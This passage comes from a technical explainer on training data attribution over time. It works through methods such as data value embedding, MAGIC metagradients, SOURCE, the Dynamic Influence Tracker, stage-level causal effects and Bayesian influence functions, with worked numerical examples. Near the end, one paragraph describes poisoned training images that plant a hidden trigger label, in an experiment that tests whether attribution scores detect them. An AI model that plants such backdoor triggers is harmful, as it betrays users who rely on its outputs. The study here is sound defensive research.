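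However, dropping the Hessian is a poor choice for measuring what survives. Without it, only weight decay, a small pull of all parameters towards zero at each step, shrinks an early gradient, and the content of later batches no longer affects the estimate. In the one-parameter run, the estimate for A's first use would be −0.25 instead of −0.0625. The proof that the error stays bounded also depends on weight decay and on training that converges, and the bound becomes looser as weight decay gets weaker. The estimates can correlate highly for whole examples over 200 epochs and still have large errors for individual early uses.

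### Data value embedding

Wang and colleagues kept the effect of later batches but replaced the Hessian with something cheaper. Their method, data value embedding, first separates the part of the unrolled formula that doesn't involve the test example:

e(z, t) = αₜ · P_(T−1) ⋯ Pₜ₊₂ Pₜ₊₁ · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

This vector is the estimated change in the final parameters from skipping z at step t. After storing it, a researcher can score the use of z at step t against any test example by taking one dot product with that example's gradient. In-Run Data Shapley, by contrast, needs the test examples before training starts.

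The approximation applies to the cross-entropy loss that language models use, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Its Hessian has two parts. One is the product of the example's gradient with itself. The other depends on the second derivatives of the predicted probability, and Wang and colleagues drop it on the assumption that the probability is nearly linear in the parameters nearby. This gives a version of the Gauss-Newton approximation:

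Hₖ ≈ (1/|Bₖ|) · Σ ∇ℓ(z′, θₖ) ∇ℓ(z′, θₖ)ᵀ, where the sum runs over all z′ in Bₖ

Write g for the gradient of z at step t and g′ for the gradient of a later example z′ at its own step k. Substituting the approximation and multiplying out the product gives a recursion:

e(z, t) = αₜ · [g − Σ (g′ · g) · e(z′, k)], where the sum runs over every later use

Each later example reduces the effect in proportion to the similarity between its gradient and g. Suppose z is used once more, with the same gradient, and αₜ times the squared length of g is 0.2 at both steps. The later use has the embedding αₜg, and the earlier one has 0.8 times that. With ten later copies instead of one, the first use would retain about 11% of its original effect. As in the one-parameter run, the model would do worse on the later copies without the early one, so they would correct it more strongly. Wang and colleagues give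 the example of a text about quantum computing, which keeps more influence if few other texts on the subject come after it. They distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting, since the model may still retain what the early text taught, even though that knowledge no longer depends on the text.

The approximation limits what the method can detect. A product of a gradient with itself never has negative curvature, so with small enough steps the method can show later updates shrinking an early change or leaving it alone, but not amplifying it.

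To compute the embeddings, the program works backwards from the last step and keeps a running matrix M, which starts at zero:

1. For every example in the current batch, compute e = αₜ · (g − Mg).
2. Add the product of each e with its own gradient, egᵀ, to M.
3. Move to the step before.

This needs the gradient of every example at the step that used it. Wang and colleagues get these gradients during training from the same layer vectors that the ghost dot-product uses. For large models, they make each of these vectors much shorter by random projection, which multiplies it by a fixed random matrix and roughly preserves dot products. They keep 1,024 numbers per layer and treat the layers as independent, so M is a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix for each layer. For a language model with 410 million parameters, the stored vectors took up 171 gigabytes. They computed and stored embeddings for 668 examples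 per second, compared with 42 examples per second for an efficient version of the influence function. They also used the embeddings to measure examples' effects on intermediate checkpoints, looking for phases in pretraining.

They checked the method's predictions by retraining on a tenth of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each of 100 randomly chosen images, they repeated training without that image, either in the last epoch only or in every epoch, and kept the batch order fixed. For a small convolutional network trained for 10 epochs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss changes was 0.82 for last-epoch removal and 0.68 for removal from every epoch. Correlations were also high for a simpler network, while predictions from influence functions had almost no correlation with the actual changes.

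These are better tests than those of Hara and colleagues and *HYDRA*, because the target is the actual change in loss. But they provide little evidence about whether an effect lasts through long training. The single-use test skips an image only in the last epoch, so at most one epoch of training follows the change. Removing an image from every epoch includes its early uses, but the summed score can be accurate even if the score for an early use is not. Wang and colleagues also used full gradients in this experiment, without the random projection that large models require.

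They also trained the digit classifiers with SGD, whereas their language models used AdamW, for which the embedding formula is only a stand-in. In another experiment, they trained an image classifier with Adam on 1,000 pictures, some of them mislabeled, and retrained it on the 20% with the highest scores. Accuracy was 39%, compared with 35% for a random 20% and 32% for the 20% chosen by influence functions. This suggests the SGD formula still finds useful data for a model trained with Adam, but the experiment doesn't test whether the formula correctly predicts how much of an early use survives.

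Hara and colleagues' bound on the error for neural networks grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the unrolled formula with true Hessians that does not grow with the length of the run, but they assume that curvature falls as training proceeds and that the learning rate is ηₜ = C/√(Tt), where C is a constant. These learning rates sum to about 2C however large T is, so a run of a million steps can move the parameters no further than a run of a thousand. Developers usually train for longer so that the model can move further, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

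### Exact derivatives from saved checkpoints

One can avoid approximating the Hessian by treating the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiating through it. The result is a metagradient, the derivative of the final loss with respect to a setting of the run. For data attribution, the setting is a weight ω on each training example's loss, equal to 1 in ordinary training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that computes metagradients for large models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applied REPLAY to data attribution.

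The calculation goes backwards, like that of Hara and colleagues:

1. Compute D, the derivative of the final test loss with respect to the final state of training.
2. Restore the state and batch of the last step, and use D to compute how the final loss would respond to each example's weight in that update.
3. Update D so that it gives the derivative with respect to the state before the step.
4. Repeat for every earlier step, and add up the responses for each example.

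The state includes Adam's running averages as well as the parameters, so each use of an example also gets credit for its later effects through those averages. In-Run Data Shapley for Adam does not credit those effects.

In the one-parameter run, D starts at 0.25. The last use of A contributes 0.1875 to the metagradient for A's weight, and D halves to 0.125. B contributes −0.0625 to the metagradient for its own weight, and D halves again. The first use of A then contributes 0.0625. The metagradient is therefore 0.25 for A's weight and −0.0625 for B's.

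Restoring the states is the hard part. Ordinary automatic differentiation stores the intermediate results of every operation, which would take terabytes even for training on handwritten digits. Saving only the state at each step takes less memory, but still too much for a large model. REPLAY saves a few states and recomputes the rest, which works as long as repeating a step gives the same result each time. With 1,000 steps, for example, it could first save the state at the start of each block of 100. It would then rerun the last block, saving every tenth state, and rerun the last ten steps, saving every state. After differentiating backwards through those ten steps, it would delete their states and move to the ten before. It would hold about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, and the forward computation would amount to about four training runs.

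Ilyas and Engstrom call the result the exact influence function. The derivative is exact up to rounding, but the prediction about removal is not, because MAGIC still estimates the effect of changing a weight from 1 to 0 by extrapolating linearly from the derivative. It would predict that removing A lowers the final loss by 0.25, when removing A actually raises the loss by 0.46875. MAGIC does eliminate the error from approximating the curvature, the optimizer or the steps between checkpoints.

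Even an exact derivative can be useless. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often produce infinite metagradients, and that the final loss can change erratically as the weights change. A derivative at one point is then little help in predicting the loss a short distance away. They could make training smoother by changing the model's design, for instance by widening the network, scaling down its final output, or moving the layers that normalise internal values. These changes slightly reduce accuracy, and the scores then describe the model trained with the modified recipe.

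As a simpler remedy, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and starting the attribution there. This is a serious limitation for questions about timing, because the scores leave out the start of training, when the model changes fastest. D also passes through every step without rescaling, and Lee and colleagues report in *MathaMAGICal* that it overflows over a full run.

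### A separate weight for each use

MAGIC returns one score per example, but the calculation already contains a score for each use. Suppose that instead of one weight for z there is a separate weight ω(z, t) for each step t that uses it. Ordinary weighting is the special case in which all these weights equal the same ω(z). By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the shared weight is the sum of the derivatives with respect to the separate ones:

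df/dω(z) = Σ ∂f/∂ω(z, t), where f is the final test loss and the sum runs over the steps t that used z

REPLAY computes the responses on the right in its second step and then adds them together. Keeping them separate takes no further differentiation, only space for one number per use. For A they are 0.0625 and 0.1875. Removing a use changes its weight from 1 to 0, which reverses the sign, so the predicted removal effects are −0.0625 and −0.1875, as in the unrolled formula. The two methods must agree for SGD when the unrolled formula uses the true Hessians. For Adam, the metagradient gives the correct first-order answer, unlike the SGD formula.

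Engstrom and colleagues have used single-step weights for a different purpose, choosing training data. They add every candidate example to the loss at one chosen step, each with a weight of zero, and compute the metagradient for those weights. A negative value means that slightly increasing an example's weight at that step would lower the final loss. They use the signs to decide which examples to include more or fewer times in the next version of the dataset. The derivative concerns only the chosen step, but they treat it as an estimate of the effect of adding a copy wherever the example occurs. With this method, a 2-billion-parameter language model reached 36.7% accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 35.2% after fine-tuning on all the data. The estimate is therefore useful for selecting data, but this result doesn't establish that an example has the same effect at every step.

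### Many test examples at once

Metagradients take a lot of compute mainly because each test loss needs its own backward pass. One pass scores all the training data for that loss, and Ilyas and Engstrom put its compute at three to five times that of training the model. Explaining 500 predictions separately would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of passes by combining test examples. The backward calculation is linear in the gradient it starts from, so starting from a weighted sum of several test gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores. A small number of well-chosen combinations can therefore give an approximation, or sketch, of the whole table of scores. To recover the row for a particular test example, they estimate how much of each measured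 combination it contains. This requires an additional forward pass through training for every backward pass.

Their two methods differ in how they choose the combinations. MAGE tries to reproduce the table as closely as possible, so test examples with large scores dominate. SPELL gives each test example equal importance, which is better for predicting removal effects across all of them. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues measured those predictions with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss changes when they removed random subsets of data and retrained. They used 500 test examples and removed 1% of the training data at a time:

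| Method | Backward passes | LDS, image classifier | LDS, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Exact metagradients | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

The language model had 92 million parameters, and the scores covered only its fine-tuning on 2,048 short passages. SPELL does better than the alternatives when compute is limited, but using a tenth as many backward passes loses more than half of the correlation. MAGE reproduces the table more accurately than SPELL but predicts the effect of removal less well, because an error that is small compared with the largest scores can overwhelm the scores of other test examples.

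The same linearity holds at every step of the backward pass, so in principle a sketch could cover separate uses of an example as well as whole examples. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues tested only whole examples. A table of uses would have a column for every example-time pair, and reaching the same accuracy might take more combinations, particularly if the scores for early and late uses follow different patterns.

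## Can training be divided into a few stages instead of thousands of steps?

Unrolling needs the parameters at every step after an example's use, or enough information to rebuild them, which a released series of checkpoints doesn't provide. Bae and colleagues designed an approximation called SOURCE that needs only a few checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each one, so a single formula can replace hundreds or thousands of steps. Their experiments used two or three segments and usually six checkpoints.

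### How SOURCE replaces steps with segments

The single-use removal effect concerns one recorded run. Because the effect on any one run may be noisy, SOURCE instead estimates the average effect over all possible batch orders from a fixed starting point. With N training examples, each example appears in a batch |B|/N times on average, so its average weight in an update is η/N.

Take segment j, which has Kⱼ steps. Write η̄ⱼ, H̄ⱼ and ḡⱼ for the learning rate, the Hessian and the example's gradient, each averaged over the segment. SOURCE also assumes that gradients and Hessians at different steps vary independently. On average, each step then multiplies an existing change in the parameters by the same matrix, so the whole segment multiplies it by:

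Cⱼ = (I − η̄ⱼH̄ⱼ)^Kⱼ ≈ exp(−η̄ⱼKⱼH̄ⱼ)

The matrix exponential acts on each direction separately. A change along a direction with curvature c shrinks by the factor exp(−η̄ⱼKⱼc).

The example's uses inside the segment also add new changes. By the end of the segment, these form a geometric series with Kⱼ terms:

bⱼ = η̄ⱼ · [I + (I − η̄ⱼH̄ⱼ) + (I − η̄ⱼH̄ⱼ)² + …] · ḡⱼ ≈ (I − Cⱼ) H̄ⱼ⁻¹ ḡⱼ

What each segment adds then has to pass through all the segments after it. With L segments, the estimate is:

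change in final parameters on removal ≈ (1/N) · [b_L + C_L b_(L−1) + C_L C_(L−1) b_(L−2) + …]

Taking the dot product with the final test gradient turns this into a change in test loss. Each term in the brackets belongs to one segment, so the calculation contains one score per example per segment.

Suppose a run has two segments of 1,000 steps, the learning rate is 0.01 throughout, and the example's gradient is 1 in every direction. The table shows the contributions before division by N:

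| Curvature | Share carried through a segment | From first segment | From second segment | Total | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 18.1 | 100 |

Almost none of the first segment's contribution lasts to the end of training in the steepest direction, while the two segments contribute nearly equally in the flattest. The influence function doesn't divide training into segments. It assumes that training had time to reach the minimum, so it overstates the total contribution in the flattest direction more than fivefold.

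### An influence function with a built-in damping constant

Within one segment and along one direction, SOURCE multiplies the gradient by (1 − exp(−η̄Kc))/c. This is close to 1/c when the curvature is high and close to η̄K when it is low. The simpler expression 1/(c + λ), with λ = 1/(η̄K), behaves in the same way and never differs from it by more than about 30%. Therefore:

bⱼ ≈ (H̄ⱼ + λI)⁻¹ ḡⱼ

This is the influence function with the usual damping constant added to the Hessian's diagonal. Researchers normally have to tune this constant, but here the learning rate and the number of steps determine it. A short run has heavy damping because the parameters had little time to move along flat directions. With a single segment, SOURCE is roughly a damped influence function that uses average gradients and curvature instead of the final ones.

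SOURCE does not track where in a segment an example occurred, just as TracInCP does not track where it occurred between checkpoints. If a text occurred exactly once, in a known segment, the same reasoning gives an estimate of bⱼ/(Kⱼ|B|) at the end of that segment, averaged over the steps at which the text could have occurred. This would suit single-pass pretraining, but Bae and colleagues tested only models trained repeatedly on the same data.

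To apply the formula to neural networks, SOURCE uses a compact approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and stores each layer's directions with their curvatures, so the exponential takes little compute. Like data value embedding, it rules out negative curvature, so SOURCE can't show an early effect growing. For momentum with factor μ, SOURCE divides the learning rate by 1 − μ. For Adam, it treats each parameter's scaling as constant within a segment. Scoring with six checkpoints takes about six times as much compute as an influence function that uses the same approximation.

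### SOURCE's retraining tests

Bae and colleagues evaluated SOURCE mainly with the LDS. They drew 100 random halves of a training set, retrained on each half several times with different random seeds, and compared the average results with the predictions. For a small network trained for 20 epochs on pictures of clothing, the results were:

| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, scores averaged over ten models |
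|---|---|---|
| SOURCE, three segments | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, averaging parameters within each segment | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracInCP | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| *HYDRA*, without the Hessian | 0.16 | 0.17 |

*HYDRA*'s low score supports the earlier concern about setting the Hessian to zero. SOURCE also did best with a single model on the other tasks, which included fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. When scores were averaged over ten models, it did best on every task except one in image classification. Every method did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example, at least partly because differences between retrained models can hide such a small effect.

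SOURCE's advantage over influence functions in these tests isn't due only to its treatment of time. The influence functions used a damping constant of 0.00000001, while the formula λ = 1/(η̄K) gives roughly 0.005 per segment for the clothing network. SOURCE already worked well with one segment, and using several typically improved it further.

Two other tests are closer to the problem SOURCE was meant to solve. In one, models were trained for only three epochs on data with 30% of the labels or target values corrupted. This time, influence functions did worse than TracInCP, and SOURCE did best. In linear models, SOURCE's lead over influence functions narrowed as training went on, which would be expected if incomplete training caused the lead.

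The other test used two-stage training. A network learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees for 20 epochs, then digits rotated by 30 degrees for 10 more. Bae and colleagues predicted how removing images from the first stage would affect the final model on digits rotated by 30 degrees. They did the same with a larger network that learned from photographs, cartoons and sketches before switching to paintings. They ran SOURCE with one segment per stage and reported only the first segment's term, C₂b₁/N₁, where N₁ is the size of the first dataset. SOURCE generally did better with one model than the other methods did with ten.

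The two-stage test gives the best evidence that SOURCE can follow an effect through later training. In the other tests, every example appears in every segment and retraining removes it from all of them, so these tests check only the sum of its segment scores, in which errors in the early and late scores could cancel.

### More accurate inverse Hessian products

EK-FAC introduces its own error, which is largest in convolutional networks, a common design for images. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this error with a method called ASTRA, which looks for the vector x that solves (H + λI)x = v. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer, measures how far it is from solving the equation, and uses EK-FAC again to choose a correction. It repeats the measurement and correction until the answer settles, usually in fewer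 than 200 rounds.

ASTRA calculates bⱼ more accurately within SOURCE. The LDS rose in almost all settings, including the three-epoch run with corrupted labels. The most striking improvement was for ordinary influence functions on a convolutional network, where the LDS for scores averaged over several models rose from 0.25 to about 0.6. The versions with and without ASTRA both used the damping constant implied by SOURCE, so damping doesn't explain the difference. Part of the poor record of influence functions therefore comes from inaccurate calculation rather than from ignoring time.

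Wang, Nguyen and colleagues kept the EK-FAC version of Cⱼ, which carries an effect through later segments, because they found no evidence that improving it helped. However, they did not test a two-stage run, where an error in Cⱼ would probably matter most. They also found that influence functions predicted the results of retraining much less accurately when restricted to directions of high curvature. Early effects last longest in flat directions, so a method that discards those directions may lose much of what early data contributed.

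### Measuring influence within a window

SOURCE measures a segment's contribution to the final model. Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, instead ask what happens between two chosen steps, t₁ and t₂. They compare the original run with a run that leaves out z from the very beginning. Let D(t) be the gap between the two runs at step t, meaning the parameters without z minus the parameters with it. The tracker measures how much the gap changes:

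window score = D(t₂) − D(t₁)

This is easy to confuse with the effect of removing only the uses of z inside the window, which is what Lee and colleagues measured when they left the dog out for 100 epochs. Let P be the product of the matrices I − ηₖHₖ for the steps in the window, and let W be the change in the parameters at t₂ from skipping only the uses inside it. To first order:

D(t₂) ≈ P · D(t₁) + W

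window score ≈ W + (P − I) · D(t₁)

The extra term, (P − I) · D(t₁), is the change the window's updates make to the gap caused by earlier uses of z. It can be large even if z never occurs in the window.

In the one-parameter run, for example, w stays at 0 without A. In the original run, w reaches 1 after the first step and 0.5 after the second, so the gap goes from −1 to −0.5. A's score for a window containing only the second step is therefore +0.5, even though that step used only B and removing A's uses inside the window would change nothing. The score comes from B's update halving a difference that A had made earlier.

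To turn the gap into an effect on the test loss, Xu and Wu multiply D(t₂) by the test gradient at t₂, multiply D(t₁) by the test gradient at t₁, and subtract. Their algorithm does this in one backward pass with two vectors:

1. Set u₂ to the test gradient at t₂ and u₁ to zero.
2. Go back one step at a time. If the step used z, add (ηₜ/|Bₜ|) · (u₂ − u₁) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ) to the score. Then replace each vector u with u − ηₜHₜu.
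3. On reaching t₁, set u₁ to the test gradient at t₁.
4. Continue in the same way to the start of training.

Other vectors can replace the test gradients, for example to follow a prediction or a single parameter. Following w itself means setting both starting vectors to 1. In the example above, when the pass reaches A's first use, u₂ has shrunk to 0.5 and u₁ is 1. Skipping that use changes w by −1, so the score is (0.5 − 1) · (−1) = 0.5, as before.

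The gap at t₁ depends on everything before it, so the pass has to go back to the first step even for a window late in training, and the tracker needs a record of the whole run up to t₂. Xu and Wu also describe a version that works from checkpoints.

They checked the tracker's accuracy by retraining without single examples. For logistic regression on census data, its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual effects, compared with 0.91 for influence functions. They scored examples over the whole of training because influence functions can't be limited to a shorter window. Over the whole of training, the tracker reduces to the ordinary unrolled estimate, so this result doesn't test its scores for shorter windows.

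The paper also uses two different measures of timing. Xu and Wu sorted examples into groups such as "early influencers" and "late bloomers" by leaving each example out for one epoch at a time, which measures W. They used the tracker's window score to compare early and late training, and found only weak correlations. An example may look unimportant late in training by one measure and important by the other.

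### Treating a whole stage as the cause

A developer may not care which text caused a behaviour, only whether it came from pretraining or fine-tuning. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, treat a stage as a medical researcher would treat a drug. They use the potential-outcomes framework from statistics, which defines the effect of a treatment as the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. Here the treatment is a set S of training steps, and the outcome is some measure γ of the final model's performance on an input x:

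effect of S = γ(x, θ_T) − γ(x, θ_T without the steps in S)

In the experiments, γ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so a positive effect means that the stage raised this probability. The shortened run still includes all the other steps, but each starts from the parameters reached so far in that run.

Skipping a step removes the entire update, not just one example's part in it. The effect therefore includes the learning rate, momentum and weight decay as well as the data. For SGD with momentum, the state of training consists of the parameters θ and a velocity v. With μ for the momentum factor, κ for weight decay and Gₖ for the batch gradient, one step is:

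vₖ₊₁ = μvₖ + Gₖ + κθₖ

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖvₖ₊₁

For a single skipped step t, the estimator starts with the actual changes in both quantities, a = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ and b = vₜ₊₁ − vₜ. It then passes them through every later step:

new b = μb + (Hₖ + κI)a

new a = a − ηₖ · (new b)

At the end, the dot product of a with the gradient of γ gives the step's estimated effect. The final a doesn't depend on x, so Zhang and colleagues can store it and use it for any test input. To score a stage, they add up the effects of its steps.

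Adding up the estimated effects of the steps in a stage produces an error that grows with the length of the stage. Suppose the first two steps of the one-parameter run form a stage. Their estimated effects on the final w are +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, which add up to zero. But skipping both steps leaves w at 0, and A's last use then takes it to 1 instead of 1.25, so the stage's actual effect is +0.25. The sum is wrong because the estimate for A assumes that B's step still happens and shrinks A's effect, when B's step is skipped too.

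It would be better to take the total movement during the stage, from 0 to 0.5, and pass it through the remaining step, which gives exactly 0.25. For an unbroken stage, this requires only the states at its two ends and a record of the later steps. Zhang and colleagues prove their error bound for this version, not for the sum. But the bound grows with the square of the stage's total movement and exponentially with the number of steps after the stage begins, so it offers little assurance for a run as long as pretraining.

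### Tests of stage effects

Zhang and colleagues trained several models in three stages with different data, then retrained with one stage missing. Later stages started from the checkpoint before the missing one, with the optimizer reset. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual effects, with the figure for a version of data value embedding adapted to stages in brackets:

| Data | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
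|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 0, 45 and 90 degrees | 0.95 (0.95) | 0.94 (0.93) | 0.95 (0.93) |
| Three sets of celebrity photographs | 0.55 (0.44) | 0.70 (0.63) | 0.84 (0.42) |
| Online comments mentioning religion, race and gender | 0.86 (0.78) | 0.98 (0.96) | 0.97 (0.85) |
| Chest X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam | 0.93 (0.96) | 0.98 (0.95) | 0.74 (0.70) |

Each correlation is computed across test examples for one stage, so it measures how well the method identifies the inputs that stage helped most. Accountability depends on identifying which stage mattered most for a given input, which these correlations don't measure.

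The third stage also needs no estimator. No training follows it, so the model without it is the checkpoint at the end of the second stage, and anyone with that checkpoint and the final one can measure the difference. Since there are no later stages to follow an effect through, the errors that keep this stage's correlations at 0.84 and 0.74 rather than 1 must come from adding up the steps within the stage or from the straight-line approximation of performance.

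A more practical test by Zhang and colleagues does compare stages. In the celebrity photographs, blonde hair is correlated with gender, so a model that learns to recognise hair colour may also learn to recognise gender. They divided the training steps into ten stages, scored each for its effect on predicting gender, and retrained the model without the two highest-scoring stages. The log-likelihood of the gender label fell by 0.113. When they left out the lowest-scoring stage instead, it rose by 0.086. In a similar test with a language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, the changes were also in the predicted directions.

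The experiments are small, with about 1,000 images per stage for the photographs and X-rays, and none removes a real pretraining stage. The largest model in the runtime tests had 410 million parameters, but the method tracked only the 788,000 parameters in a small add-on used for fine-tuning. Scoring took about one and a half times as long as the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method can work for much larger models.

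### Where to put the boundaries

In most of their tests of SOURCE, Bae and colleagues cut the run into equal thirds. For two-stage training, they put the boundary where the dataset changed. Xu and Wu's tracker accepts any window, but to compare stages they looked for change points in the overall training loss. Zhang and colleagues mostly use stages the developer declared. They also tried single steps, the ten stages in the gender test, and a boundary at the step where they cut the learning rate to a tenth.

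A misplaced boundary in SOURCE makes the estimate less accurate, because the formula uses the average learning rate and average curvature of each segment. Suppose a segment has 500 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and curvature of 0.1, followed by 500 with a learning rate of 0.001 and curvature of 1. About 37% of an earlier change survives these steps. SOURCE would average the learning rates to 0.0055 and the curvatures to 0.55, which gives an estimate of only 5%. Placing a boundary where the learning rate changes removes this error. Merging two stages with different datasets adds another error, since the formula then credits an example from the first dataset for uses in the second stage that never took place.

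More segments make the averages more realistic but require more checkpoints and computation. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large language model is pretraining, in which case dividing training into equal thirds could be a poor choice. They suggest detecting the changes automatically but haven't yet tried it.

For the tracker and for stage effects, moving a boundary changes what the score measures, though the formula remains valid. A stage that combines a helpful stretch with a harmful one can get a score near zero. Change points in the overall loss may also miss a shift that affects only a few examples, because the loss averages over all of them.

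Sometimes the examples that cause a behavior are spread throughout training, so dividing it into stages can't isolate them. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on data that included poisoned pictures, which teach the model to give a chosen label whenever a hidden trigger is present. When they confined the poisoned pictures to certain batches, the scores clearly identified those batches. When they spread the pictures across every batch, the scores no longer separated poisoned from clean data. They recommend scoring individual examples in such cases.

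## Can the same example help at one stage and harm at another?

In the one-parameter run, both uses of A lowered the test loss, but a third use at w = 1.25 would raise it. Lee and colleagues argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that reversals like this occur regularly in neural networks, because networks learn in stages and different aspects of the same data are useful at each one. They tested the idea on a small linear network and on language models with 3 million and 14 million parameters.

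The Bayesian influence function (BIF) uses a single checkpoint to estimate how sensitive the loss on one example is to the weight of another at that point in training. This differs from both immediate credits and removal effects.

### Influence as a covariance

The ordinary influence function assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. The Bayesian version replaces this minimum with a probability distribution over parameters, called the posterior, that favours settings with a low training loss:

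p(θ) ∝ φ(θ) · exp(−Σ βᵢℓᵢ(θ)), where the sum runs over the training examples

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, βᵢ is its weight (normally 1), and φ is the prior, the distribution assumed before any data. The BIF of example i on example j is the rate at which the average of ℓⱼ under this distribution changes with βᵢ. Raising βᵢ lowers the probability of settings where ℓᵢ is high, and differentiating gives:

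dE[ℓⱼ]/dβᵢ = −E[ℓᵢℓⱼ] + E[ℓᵢ]E[ℓⱼ] = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

If parameter settings with low loss on i also tend to have low loss on j, the covariance is positive and giving i more weight lowers the loss on j. A negative BIF therefore means that i helps j, which is the opposite of the sign convention for immediate credits.

No one can average over every possible setting of a neural network. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, therefore restrict the distribution to the neighbourhood of a checkpoint θ\* and draw samples from it:

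1. Start at θ\*.
2. Take a small gradient step on a random batch, with a pull back towards θ\* of strength γ, and add random noise.
3. Record the loss on every example of interest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds of times, usually in several independent chains, and compute the covariances between the recorded losses.

If θ\* is a minimum, the leading term of the result is the ordinary influence function with γ as its damping constant. The samples also capture effects of the loss surface's shape that gradients and a single Hessian miss. The method needs no Hessian and works at checkpoints far from any minimum. It also needs no fitting beforehand, which is convenient for a study that covers many checkpoints. On the largest language models that Kreer and colleagues timed, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries, but it was about five times slower on a small image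 classifier.

An example can have a BIF at a checkpoint even if the model hasn't trained on that example yet. Lee and colleagues give an unseen example a weight of 0 instead of 1 and take the same derivative at 0, which gives the effect of starting to include it. In practice, the sampler can take its gradient steps on one set of texts and record losses on another.

This is also why the BIF doesn't measure how much an example's past uses contributed. It contains no record of which batches used an example, and because covariance is symmetric, the influence of i on j always equals the influence of j on i. In the one-parameter run, in samples close to w = 0, A's loss and the test loss would fall together as w rises, so A helps there. Close to w = 1.25, a higher w lowers A's loss but raises the test loss, so A harms there. Both results describe what more of A would do at that point.

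### Why learning in stages could reverse an influence

Lee and colleagues base their predictions on singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with many equally good parameter settings. A regular model, which is simpler, has one best setting and an invertible Hessian there. As data accumulates, its posterior narrows smoothly around that setting.

Neural networks are singular, partly because different parameter settings can give the same model. A two-layer linear network with one unit per layer multiplies its input by ab, so a = 1, b = 6 and a = 2, b = 3 are the same model. Singular learning theory measures this kind of freedom around a solution with the learning coefficient, λ. The volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With one parameter, a loss of w² gives λ = 1/2, and the flatter loss w⁴ gives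 λ = 1/4. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but in a singular one it can be much smaller. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many settings are nearly as good as the best one.

Suppose that two regions of parameter space, U and V, contain competing solutions. After n examples, according to the formula that Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use to describe this competition, the odds are approximately:

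log [p(V)/p(U)] ≈ n · (L_U − L_V) − (λ_V − λ_U) · log n

L is the average loss of each solution. Suppose V's average loss is 0.01 lower than U's, but its learning coefficient is 5 higher. At 1,000 examples the right-hand side is 10 − 34.5, so nearly all the probability is on U. At 10,000 it is 100 − 46, so nearly all the probability is on V. The two are equally probable at about 4,170 examples, and V's share rises from 5% to 95% over only about 700 examples. Such a switch is called a phase transition, and the theory predicts that learning can proceed through a series of them, each moving to a solution that is less simple but fits better.

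To see what a transition does to influence, let π_U and π_V be the probabilities of the two regions, which add up to 1. Write μᵢ(U) for the average loss on example i within U, and similarly for the others. Within U, the average of the product ℓᵢℓⱼ is Cov_U(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + μᵢ(U)μⱼ(U). Taking the weighted average over both regions and subtracting the product of the overall means leaves:

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = π_U Cov_U(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + π_V Cov_V(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + π_U π_V · [μᵢ(U) − μᵢ(V)] · [μⱼ(U) − μⱼ(V)]

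The first two terms are the average influence within a phase. The last term comes from the difference between phases. It is zero when all the probability is in one region and largest when the regions are equally likely. It is also largest for examples whose losses change most between U and V.

For example, suppose the covariance is 0.1 within U and −0.1 within V, and that moving from U to V lowers the loss on both examples by 1:

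| Probability of V | Within-phase covariance | Between-phase covariance | BIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

The examples help each other a little before the transition and much more during it, but harm each other afterwards. Lee and colleagues therefore predict that influence can change sign and can peak at transitions.

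A peak would be better evidence for the theory than a change of sign. The one-parameter model is regular and has no phases, but A's influence still reverses when w passes 1 during training. The claim that regular models have static influence applies to a model that has settled at its minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training generally hasn't settled, whether or not the model is regular.

### The dog and the sparrow

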